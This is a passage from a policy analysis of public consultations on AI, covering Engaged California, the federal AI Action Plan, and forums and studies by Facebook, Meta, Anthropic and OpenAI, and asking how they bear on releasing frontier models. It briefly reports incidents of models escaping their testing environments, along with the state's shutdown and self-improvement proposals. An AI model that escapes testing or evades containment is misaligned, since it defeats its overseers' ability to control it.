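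Those numbers are invented. The real distortion could be smaller, or enthusiasts could be over-represented instead. The state also said in its launch announcement, *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time*, that the discussion groups would reflect the California workforce. That makes sense for questions about work. But the state eventually reported on the broader subject of how Californians think AI should be "built, used, and governed", and the workforce is a less suitable group for that because retired people and full-time carers have a stake in it too.

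A survey of Californians provides a rough check on the results of Engaged California. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most Californians were concerned about a range of AI risks, especially privacy, spam, misinformation and cybersecurity, and that large majorities supported policies to reduce them, such as protecting whistleblowers and workers whose jobs are at risk. Participants in Engaged California gave their strongest support to three themes: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely.

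Both groups evidently want more regulation, which makes it less likely that the consultation attracted an unusual minority. The environmental theme is harder to explain. Volunteers may care more than other Californians about data centres, but the two exercises also asked different questions and took place about a year apart. Carnegie is an interested party, because its California office helps to develop Engaged California.

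Outsiders can examine the answers, since the state has made the raw data available and treats publishing its code and methods as a principle. This matters because the state used a language model to sort the comments, and officials looked for policy ideas in comments that people had not phrased as proposals. For example, a translator who writes that she lost her main client to a chatbot might want retraining, compensation or a ban, and whoever turns her complaint into a recommendation has to choose among them.

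### Did people feel heard?

Officials have made large claims about their consultations. The launch announcement says the ratio of participation to contribution in the two pilots shows that people "invest in the process" when they feel genuinely heard. A product manager at the Office of Data and Innovation wrote that three engagements prove deliberative democracy works in California.

The figures do not support this. More than 1,450 state employees contributed over 2,500 ideas, or about 1.7 each, before the state had responded to any of them, so the number can hardly measure whether they felt heard. In the Los Angeles pilot, the Office of Data and Innovation invited more than 3,000 affected residents and received over 2,500 comments and 3,977 votes on policy options. That is a respectable response from people who had just been through a disaster, but these counts also measure activity rather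 than whether people felt heard.

To measure acceptance, researchers would have to ask both participants and a sample of other Californians what they thought of the decisions that followed. The experiments in Flanders and Ireland suggest that their answers would depend on whether the state acted on the advice and whether people noticed. The exercise had 2,700 participants in a state of 39 million people, so few residents would learn of it except through the news.

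### What the state did with the answers

Two weeks after the questionnaire opened, Newsom signed *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which deals with AI's effects on work. Its fourteenth item directs departments to incorporate the findings from Engaged California "to the extent practicable" into all the tasks in the order. This is a firmer promise than most consultations offer, because it specifies both the findings and the work they should inform. But an agency can easily avoid it by deciding that using a finding was not practicable, and the order creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court.

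A more immediate problem was delay. The state had planned to publish the findings in September but announced them on 13 October, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened or fell due |
|---|---|
| 7 May | Questionnaire opens |
| 21 May | Newsom signs the order on AI and work |
| 2 July | Questionnaire closes |
| 19 August | Deadline for a review of research on AI and jobs, and for a public dashboard on employment |
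| 30 September | Newsom signs new protections for workers |
| 13 October | State announces the report on residents' priorities |
| 15 October | Deadline for reviews of collective bargaining and training, and for ideas on steering AI towards the public good |
| 17 November | Deadline for advice on layoff notices and support for displaced workers |

The first deadlines passed before the report came out. Agencies then had two days to read it before the 15 October deadline and about five weeks before the November ones. Officials may have seen the comments earlier, since they belonged to the same government and the questionnaire had been closed for three months. The late report therefore makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether agencies listened to the public, but it does not prove that they ignored the comments.

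The order also gives some groups a more direct way to contribute than the public has. The labour agency must consult unions and employers when it reviews collective bargaining. Another agency must consult academics and the private sector about how to encourage AI that serves the public. Its options may include making AI companies spend part of their revenue on such projects, so the companies that might have to pay are among those it must consult. The state will also produce twice-yearly summaries of business feedback on technology and hiring until the end of 2027, whereas Engaged California's questionnaire on AI was open for eight weeks.

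These groups are worth consulting because employers know why they are hiring fewer people, and a union can describe what happened when a warehouse introduced new software. But anyone judging the influence of the 2,700 participants would have to separate it from that of organisations advising the same officials on the same tasks.

The worker protections of 30 September show how difficult that is. The governor announced them in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), thirteen days before he announced the residents' report. The new laws limit how employers can use AI to fire, overrule or monitor workers, and *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as a substantial success for the unions. Many participants may have wanted the same laws, but if so, they got them through the legislature and a union campaign, not through the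 consultation.

### Four experts and an off switch

California made its most important proposals about frontier models through a different process. In September, Newsom issued a separate executive order on independent oversight of AI companies and a possible "kill switch" for dangerous models. Five days later he appointed four experts to advise on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), the proposals already under consideration included placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies and requiring the companies to develop an emergency shut-off.

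The state published its recommendations on 18 November, two months after the order. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises these. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment. In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

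These recommendations directly concern how companies release and run frontier models. The Government Operations Agency wrote them after consulting the four experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The same agency oversees the development of Engaged California, so the state had a way to ask the public.

Some of the recommendations match what participants wanted. They had asked for accountability and safety rules, and one suggested testing models for bias before release. But the state had already listed outside evaluators and the shut-off in September, before it announced the residents' findings. The cap on self-improvement was not among the examples it gave then. The state explained its new proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their testing environments, and these are a more likely reason for the cap than a questionnaire about jobs.

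Relying on experts was defensible, because a government has reason to hurry if models are escaping from tests, and most people cannot say how an emergency shutdown should work. Engaged California took more than five months from launch to announcing its findings, over twice as long as the expert process. However, a cap on self-improvement, like any risk threshold, also depends on how much risk people will accept. The state could have included a question about it in the questionnaire it was already sending out in May.

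California had separated experts from the public before. Researchers whom Newsom had convened published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Anyone could comment on the draft, but its length and technical content effectively limited who did. It drew just over 60 submissions, mostly from academics, industry and non-governmental organisations.

### Making the programme permanent

A bill by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin would write Engaged California into state law. The Assembly passed it on 21 May with 72 votes in favour, and it went to a Senate committee in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Office of Data and Innovation* (2026).

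The analysis of the California Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) shows that the bill would address several weaknesses of the 2026 exercise. The leaders of both legislative chambers and the head of the Government Operations Agency could choose topics, so the governor's administration would no longer control the agenda alone. The Office of Data and Innovation would have to report each year on who had taken part, how it had found them, what they had recommended and what had happened to the previous year's recommendations. This would give outsiders a regular record of whether agencies acted on recommendations, although an agency could still comply by reporting that it had done nothing.

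The bill would let outside organisations help pay for the programme but bar them from choosing topics or joining the deliberation. This rule is useful because an AI company could otherwise fund a discussion of AI and suggest the question. A funder might still have influence if it also helped design the platform or write the background material. Project Liberty, which builds technology for online deliberation, wrote in support of the bill, and its institute is one of the advisers on Engaged California. It has declared its experience openly, and an organisation with relevant skills is an obvious choice of adviser, but the state would need to monitor its advisers as well as its funders.

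Recommendations also can't change anything until someone reads them, however representative the people who wrote them are. California's Office of Data and Innovation is helping the state's environmental agency build tools for a backlog of public comments that nobody has examined.

### Ten thousand comments on a national plan

The federal government used the older method, an open request for comments. In early 2025 the White House asked what a national AI Action Plan should include. The comment period closed on 15 March, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 comments. The White House (2025) presented the number of comments as a sign of Americans' deep interest in the future of AI.

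Most of the comments came from individuals. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 submissions from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, professional bodies and similar organisations, or 7.5 per cent of the total. Industry therefore sent only a small share of the comments, but that share is weak evidence of whose arguments officials used.

*The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examines the submissions from organisations, including large technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society groups. These are easier to analyse than thousands of personal comments. They show what each sector wanted but not what most respondents wanted, since the great majority wrote for themselves.

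The largest AI developers asked for help competing with China. Tech Brew (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their proposals in terms of national security. OpenAI mainly wanted lighter regulation. It asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and said state legislators had proposed nearly 800 that year. The year before, it had opposed SB 1047, an ambitious California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The federal consultation was about national priorities in general, but it had some bearing on frontier models, because California might have lost the power to set rules for testing and releasing them if Washington had overridden state laws as OpenAI wanted.

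The order of events makes it hard to establish that industry captured the plan. President Trump had already signed an executive order on "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in AI", and the White House requested comments in order to carry it out. Vice President JD Vance had made clear that the administration wanted less "hand-wringing about safety". Companies that asked for lighter regulation were therefore asking for something the government already intended to do. The White House also invited comments before it published any draft, so researchers have no earlier text to compare with the final plan.

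The request also limited the influence of critics. People who thought AI companies needed stricter rules could write in and explain why, but the administration had already decided to remove barriers and was asking how to do it. Even a suggestion that reached the plan had no legal force of its own. IAPP points out that the plan does not bind federal agencies, unlike the three executive orders that accompanied it, on "woke AI", permits for data centres and technology exports.

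### Do companies win with better evidence?

The share of responses that come from individuals varies greatly between consultations. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares calls for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, individuals sent 161 responses (36 per cent of the total), firms sent 106 and non-profits sent 65. In another country, individuals sent 74 per cent of responses. In the third, one individual responded (1.4 per cent of the total).

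The paper attributes the differences to how governments publicised and designed the consultations, and to what worried people in each country. Officials therefore have considerable influence over who responds, and a government that hears only from organisations cannot simply blame public indifference. The paper's subtitle gives its broader conclusion that policymakers "are not really listening" to citizens' concerns about AI, and a good mix of respondents would not be enough to change that.

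Studies of other industries have found that businesses gain influence by supplying technical detail. AI companies might have an even greater advantage, because they know things about their models that nobody else does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) tested part of this idea by examining the evidence cited in public comments on AI. Contrary to what the usual account of capture would predict, industry commenters cited mostly informal sources such as websites, and they cited significantly less evidence of every type than other groups, except individuals whose comments contained little information.

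More than half of all commenters cited their own work. Businesses cited their own work most often when they cited preprints, which are research papers posted online before journal review. The study concludes that the risk comes from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce evidence they produced themselves, not from industry as a whole.

This is evidence against a crude version of the capture charge, but it covers only companies' public written comments. A company with good access to officials can present its best evidence at a meeting. It may also need little evidence if officials already agree with it, or if it supplies legal wording, as the most successful commenter did in Carpenter and colleagues' study of US financial rules. A short list of sources could therefore mean that AI companies have little influence through comments, or that their influence does not depend on citations.

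A small set of repeat players could matter a great deal in decisions about frontier models. Only a few companies build such models, and they run many of the tests that show what the models can do. The developer's own research may be the most relevant evidence a regulator has on whether a new model is dangerous. The regulator can reasonably cite that research, but could not check it without independent results. California's proposal for outside testing addresses this problem more directly than additional public comments would.

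### Which consultations reached model release?

| Exercise | What officials wanted to know | Who contributed | Connection with releasing frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's draft frontier report, 2025 | What was wrong or missing in a draft on frontier AI policy | Just over 60 submissions, mostly from academics, industry and non-governmental organisations | Direct, as advice on state policy |
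| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Which actions a national plan should include | 10,068 comments, about 755 of them from organisations | Indirect, through the regulation of developers |
| Engaged California, 2026 | How AI affects work and what government should do | Over 2,700 volunteers | Only where participants raised it themselves |
| California's frontier recommendations, 2026 | How to verify safety claims and shut down dangerous models | Four experts and the Office of Emergency Services | Direct, through testing and shutdown powers |

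California heard from far more people about AI's effects on work than about the rules for frontier models. Some participants who were asked about their jobs also volunteered views on how companies should build and release AI. They proposed testing models before release and making companies "open up their black box". The difference in numbers may reflect a belief that people can speak only about what they have experienced, and these proposals are evidence against that belief.

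## What happened when AI companies asked the public?

A company that consults its users can act on their answer within days, without waiting for a legislature, but it can also ignore the answer without facing an election. Facebook once promised, conditionally, to follow its users' answer, but none of the later AI consultations included such a promise.

### Facebook's thirty per cent rule

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so it could keep using people's information for advertising after they had left the site. After users and privacy groups protested, Facebook backed down and offered its users a say in future changes. *A Democracy called Facebook*, by Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos, describes the rules. Facebook would publish each proposed change to its terms or data policy and invite comments, normally for thirty days. If more than 7,000 people commented, users would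 vote, and the result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part.

Facebook held three votes. The percentages of users below are rounded.

| Vote | People voting | Share of users | Result | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | About 640,000 | 0.32% | 74% for the new terms | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones |
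| December 2012 | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old policies | Adopted the new ones, which ended the voting |

Turnout in the first vote missed the 30 per cent threshold by a factor of almost a hundred, but Facebook announced that it would treat the result as valid anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook applied the threshold in 2012, when voters disagreed with the company. Its general counsel had said after the first vote that it would lower the threshold, according to IT Pro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but the threshold was still 30 per cent in 2012. By then the site had more than four times as many users, so a binding vote needed more than four times as many voters.

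The Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice your vote* called the June 2012 vote a farce and argued that Facebook had designed it to fall short. Engelmann and colleagues partly support this. Facebook had cut the comment period to seven or fourteen days for some proposals, and users had to accept or reject a whole document. Elliot Schrage, the company's head of communications, wrote in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that it had told users about the last vote by email and in their news feeds. Some users complained of finding the email in a spam folder after voting closed. Facebook knew its messages could raise turnout, because an experiment on 61 million of its users had shown this in the 2010 congressional elections.

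However, better publicity would not have been enough, because the last vote needed about 475 times as many voters as it got. Even a threshold of 1 per cent, like Madrid's, would have required some 10 million people to compare two versions of a privacy policy. A turnout threshold also, in effect, counts everyone who doesn't vote as siding with the company.

Facebook had a reasonable case for not obeying the 2012 voters, who were as self-selected as the Europeans who responded to the consultation on clock changes. The privacy activist Max Schrems had set up a website to gather the 7,000 comments that triggered the June vote, and many of the comments before the last vote were copied from a template. But Facebook could have put the question to a random sample of its users, which would have solved both the turnout and self-selection problems. Instead, it kept the comment periods, which Schrage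 credited with changes such as clearer wording on how Facebook shares data with its affiliates.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta, Facebook's parent company, sought public input again in 2022, this time from recruited samples of the population. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) describes a pilot on climate misinformation, followed by a forum of over 6,000 people in 32 countries on bullying in virtual worlds. Meta says the forum played a direct role in its decision to offer "mute assist", a tool based on automatic speech detection, to people who build such worlds.

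Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran Meta's first forum on generative AI over a weekend in October 2023 (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta chose. About a third were interested in taking part, and 1,545 did. They discussed 38 proposals in small groups over video, with arguments for and against each one, and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without any discussion, so that the researchers could check whether the discussion had caused any shift in opinion.

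This was a far better sample than Facebook's voters, and the researchers weighted it by age, sex and education. The answers were still not easy to turn into instructions. The table shows how many participants supported three proposals about what people may do with a chatbot, after deliberation.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be limited to friendly companionship, not romance | 78% | 78% | 77% | 73% |
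| Informed users may use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance | 38% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Users may use chatbots in any way they like within the law, informed or not | 64% | 47% | 48% | 42% |

In Brazil, 78 per cent wanted no romance and 64 per cent wanted no limits except the law, so at least 42 per cent supported both. A company could quote either figure. The result against romance is more reliable because it addresses that behaviour specifically, and it was among the clearest of the forum.

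Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the results informed the company's approach to what chatbots remember about people, its notices about AI features, and its decision to give AI agents a more neutral manner by default. The page does not mention romance. It cites an "overwhelming consensus" that chatbots should draw on past conversations if users know about it, a view that Broxmeyer had attributed in 2024 to a majority.

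Outsiders cannot check whether this is true, because Meta did not publish what it had planned before the forum. Meta sells personalised products, so it would probably have wanted chatbots with memories anyway. The forum is more likely to have influenced the neutral default, since a livelier chatbot might have kept people talking for longer.

Taking part also seems to have made people view AI more favorably. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points. People may have learned something useful, but a company that makes chatbots benefits from this shift whether or not it follows their advice.

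Meta held a second forum on generative AI in October 2024, with 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. One of its two main questions was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should. Participants backed personalisation as long as users could see and control it. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* calls the findings a helpful perspective but names no product that changed because of them. This is disappointing because Meta had promised to disclose more about how it used the results, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. The release also says that the lab would call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened.

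The format spread to other firms in November 2025, when Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in a forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the 503 participants from the United States and India were comfortable with agents doing repetitive, low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those if the user had to approve the final step, a rule that a bank or a delivery company could readily adopt. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* quotes approving statements from Cohere and Meta, neither of which commits the company to anything specific, and says that more companies would join another forum in 2026.

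### Anthropic trains a model on the public's rules

Anthropic went further in one respect by building a model from what people told it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, Anthropic, 2023).

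A survey company chose the 1,002 participants to match the American adult population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had given confused answers in a trial run. They expected this to have little effect on the sample, but they also cite a March 2023 survey in which only 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. Meta's forum may also have overrepresented people familiar with generative AI, even without a filter. Nearly 60 per cent of its American participants had already used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and non-users tended to be more cautious.

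Participants voted on each other's statements in Polis and wrote 1,127 of their own. Several steps lay between those statements and a trained model:

1. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything that a model's principles could not affect, which left 275 statements.
2. The researchers ranked these by group-informed consensus, the Polis score that rewards agreement across opinion groups. They worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
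3. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
4. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. During training, a model compares possible responses against the principles and learns to produce the kind that fits them better.

Both models had the same data, settings and random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the two texts. The texts shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people, and it mostly described good behaviour, while Anthropic's listed behaviour to avoid.

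The two models were equally good at mathematics and language. The public model scored lower for bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested, including disability. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that have factual answers. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

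The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions resembled Americans' own answers slightly less than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group. This is probably not a failure, because participants had asked for an impartial assistant, so the model more often refused to give an opinion. A company trying to reflect the public's views would have built a different model from one following the public's instructions.

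Huang and colleagues concede that they could not directly measure whether a model obeys its constitution. Their selection method also required a statement to have a consensus score of about 0.72, so a principle that one of the two opinion groups disliked had almost no chance of inclusion. This is a sensible way to write rules that most people can accept, but it leaves the developer to decide contentious questions.

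The effect on Anthropic's products was small. When it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. Roughly half of the public's 95 ideas had no counterpart in the company's text, so it could have added dozens. Some were no doubt too vague to add, but Anthropic did not publicly assess each one.

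By January 2026 Anthropic had replaced its earlier constitution with one that Landemore traces to a small internal team. IT Pro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* says the outside experts who helped came from fields such as law, psychology and philosophy. Neither account mentions the public. The new text may well contain values the 1,002 Americans would recognise, such as honesty, but Anthropic would have included those without asking anyone.

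### OpenAI's grants and its survey of a thousand people

vTaiwan was one of the ten teams that won OpenAI's 2023 grants. Its report, *Recursive Public*, recommends following broad discussions of priorities with new ones on narrower decisions. It also warns that future deliberations will be meaningful only if organisers connect them to outcomes that matter to participants, such as a specific decision or a law.

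Two years later, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) described a new study as the company's first step in testing a process "end-to-end", from collecting people's preferences to changing its rules. This suggests that the grants had produced designs and lessons but had not changed the rules.

The 2025 study concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English, though they could write in their own language. OpenAI showed each of them 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the right answer, with four possible responses to each. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked the responses, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer.

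OpenAI then asked its GPT-5 Thinking model to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's discussion of the study's limits suggests that it counted agreement pair by pair. If so, a random ranking would score 50 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent means that a typical participant and the model disagreed about roughly one of the six pairs in each set of four responses.

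The 80 per cent agreement is high, but it may not all be agreement with the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had previously learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may show only that a model trained to please people can predict what pleases them. The figure also depends on the prompts. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so more questions about pornography would have lowered it. More questions about medical uncertainty would presumably have raised it, because agreement was high on honesty and humility.

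OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes by hand, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to treat indirect hints of suicidal intent, but could not have read a million responses.

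OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, deferred some and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It said it was less likely to accept changes to rules that ranked higher in the Model Spec's order of priority, especially rules that customers and users cannot override.

There are decent reasons for some of the refusals. A participant may find one persuasive political message harmless, but OpenAI has to consider what happens if somebody generates a million of them. Participants also judged each answer separately, without weighing one principle against another. But OpenAI could have explained these considerations to them and asked again. It also did not show participants the final proposals, and it admits that it may have misinterpreted what they meant.

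Even so, this is the best evidence that an AI company has changed its rules in response to the public. The Model Spec existed before the study, so readers can compare the earlier text with the later one. OpenAI also released the data, so other researchers can draw up their own list of amendments and compare it with OpenAI's.

### What nobody asked

None of these exercises asked the public whether or when a company should release a model, or what the risk threshold should be. Nearly all the questions concerned default behaviour. The forum on AI agents came closest to addressing deployment, but it asked about permitted uses, specifically which tasks people would hand over and under what conditions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* pointed out that companies were already deploying agents while the debate went on.

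The designs made it hard for participants to raise the question of whether a model should be released. Anthropic's moderators removed statements that a model's principles could not affect, including one that AI should report illegal activity. They would presumably also have removed a statement that the company should delay its next model. OpenAI's participants could rank four answers but could not say that the model should not be on the market. Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum only if it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". This criterion is a sensible way to get lasting advice from an expensive event, but it rules out questions about a particular release.

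Meta once asked people who should decide the rules for a technology, according to the company. The question was part of a November 2025 forum on wearable devices with 550 people from India and the United States. An AI developer could ask a similar sample the same question about its next model.

### The charge of participation-washing

By 2024 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy. Malkin and Alnemr (2024) compare these projects in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*. Critics suspect such projects of participation-washing, a danger OpenAI itself named when it announced its grants.

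These exercises are open to much criticism. The companies chose the topics, Meta chose the countries, and OpenAI chose the prompts. Each company decided what to do with the answers and then reported on its own response. Independent partners improved the exercises. Stanford's lab published the awkward result on romance, and outside organisations checked the briefing materials for the forum on agents. But the partners had no say in what the companies did next. They also have interests of their own. Siu, who argues in print for letting the public govern AI, is associate director of the lab that runs Meta's forums.

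On the other hand, a company that wanted only good publicity would probably not have trained a second model at its own expense, or published data that outsiders could use against it. OpenAI volunteered that a process with so many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy". Participants in Meta's 2023 forum rated it at least 8 out of 10, though that measures how much they valued the event, not whether it changed anything.

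The companies usually reply that these are first steps. A Meta manager told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how to bring public input into its system but that "the commitment is very real". If so, later exercises should improve on earlier ones. The samples have clearly improved since Facebook's votes, and so has the information that participants receive, but participants have less formal power. Facebook's users could in theory veto a policy, which would count as delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, while every AI exercise since has been consultation. That veto never stopped anything, so losing it matters less than it might seem, but no company has offered a better-designed one.

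The companies also say that public input complements other safeguards. OpenAI called its grants a complement to regulation, and Broxmeyer describes Meta's forums as a complement to expert advice. Facebook's history shows that other safeguards can also become a reason to reconsider public input. In June 2012, Schrage announced in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* that the company would review its voting system, partly because regulators now provided "a new layer of accountability". He cited a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that required regular privacy audits, and an audit by the Irish data protection authority. Five months later, Facebook proposed ending the votes.

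Schrage had a point, but only where a regulator has power over the decision in question. A regulator that can order an audit protects users better than a vote in which 0.04 per cent of them take part. The Federal Trade Commission had such power over Facebook, since its audits covered the privacy practices that users had been voting on.

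## Does the evidence carry over to decisions about releasing frontier models?

Nearly all the research on who takes part in consultations, whether people accept the results and whether officials act on them comes from city budgets, planning meetings, draft laws and regulations. None of the AI companies' own exercises asked about releasing models. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps 131 projects that involve people in AI, and only 33 of them had any participation at the deployment stage, compared with 85 in which people helped to define the problem. Predicting what a consultation on releasing a frontier model would achieve therefore requires arguing by analogy.

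The evidence carries over better for the failings of consultation than for its benefits. Self-selection and lobbying follow from what people stand to gain, and the stakes in AI are larger than in a zoning dispute. The benefits depend more on the setting. Acceptance rose when people could see that the authorities had followed the advice, and councils carried out proposals most often when they had set money aside and their staff agreed.

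### From the town hall to the AI lab

The most obvious difference between past consultations and frontier model releases is time. Iceland's constitutional council worked for about four months, and Engaged California took more than five to produce its findings. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had previously called for 60 (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Nobody can recruit, brief and convene an assembly in 14 days. The evidence that strangers can deliberate well comes from exercises with more preparation, so it is weak evidence about a panel assembled in a hurry. Consulting while a question is still open remains good advice, but for AI that means asking months before a model is ready.

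Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to applying this evidence to frontier models. Voters in Rio Grande do Sul could read every project on the ballot, whereas a lab's test results may contain trade secrets or show an attacker how to get round its safeguards. Hudson traced the public's influence in Iceland by comparing published drafts, and respondents in Flanders knew whether the government had followed its assembly. If a lab cannot publish its reasons, outsiders can neither measure how much the public influenced its decision nor react to that influence. They can still react to a flattering description of the process, probably written by the lab.

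Frontier models are also hard to understand, and not only for the public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. In US rulemaking, providing technical detail was the most reliable way to influence decisions. Such detail probably matters even more in decisions about releasing frontier models, because developers run many of the tests themselves.

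Experts also haven't settled how much harm a risk threshold should allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no stated way to measure them. The scores cover only the published policies, so a company may be more careful in practice. Still, the evidence that ordinary people can weigh competing priorities, from Finland's snowmobile debate to Meta's forums, applies to the open question of how much harm to allow.

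A city can replace a badly designed playground, but some mistakes in releasing a model are permanent. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, or undo an attack that a model helped someone carry out. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible disaster would remove the chance to learn. This weakens any argument for releasing first and correcting mistakes later, including the FixMyStreet finding that people come back when somebody fixes their first problem. Irreversibility also makes a power to delay less risky than a power to approve, because a company that waits too long loses money and its customers go without useful tools, but it can still release the model later.

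The people affected by a decision are also harder to identify. Rio Grande do Sul's voters lived in the regions that would get the money, while a frontier model can harm people in countries that have no say over the company or its regulator. Cohen and Suzor note in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (2024) that the relevant public for a general-purpose model keeps changing as new uses appear. People outside an assembly accept it partly because its members seem like them, so an American panel might reassure Americans but not Nigerians. The warnings about self-selection apply more strongly here, because a company can reach its own users far more easily than anyone else.

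The analogy is weakest on enforcement. A council that breaks a promise may lose an election, and an agency that ignores a serious objection may lose in court. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which is about 80,000 times the maximum fine for one violation.

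The Spanish councils' record is therefore a poor guide to what a company would do. But support from insiders, who at a lab are the executives and the launch team, should matter just as much. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks every developer to state publicly who can stop a deployment, rather than just recommend stopping it. It compares a deployment to a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any one station holds the countdown. Most of the twelve frameworks don't make clear who has the final decision.

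### The case for regulators

Unlike voluntary consultations, legislatures and regulators can bind every developer in their jurisdiction, including those that would never consult the public. They can also demand confidential test results and punish anyone who leaks them. Voters can remove legislators, and courts can overrule regulators.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a US law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to control the pace of frontier development. Ortutay reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run mandatory tests, and that the law could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing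 the Frontier Essay*, states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei has an interest in such a law because a cautious lab loses less ground if its rivals must slow down too, but that is also a good argument for the law.

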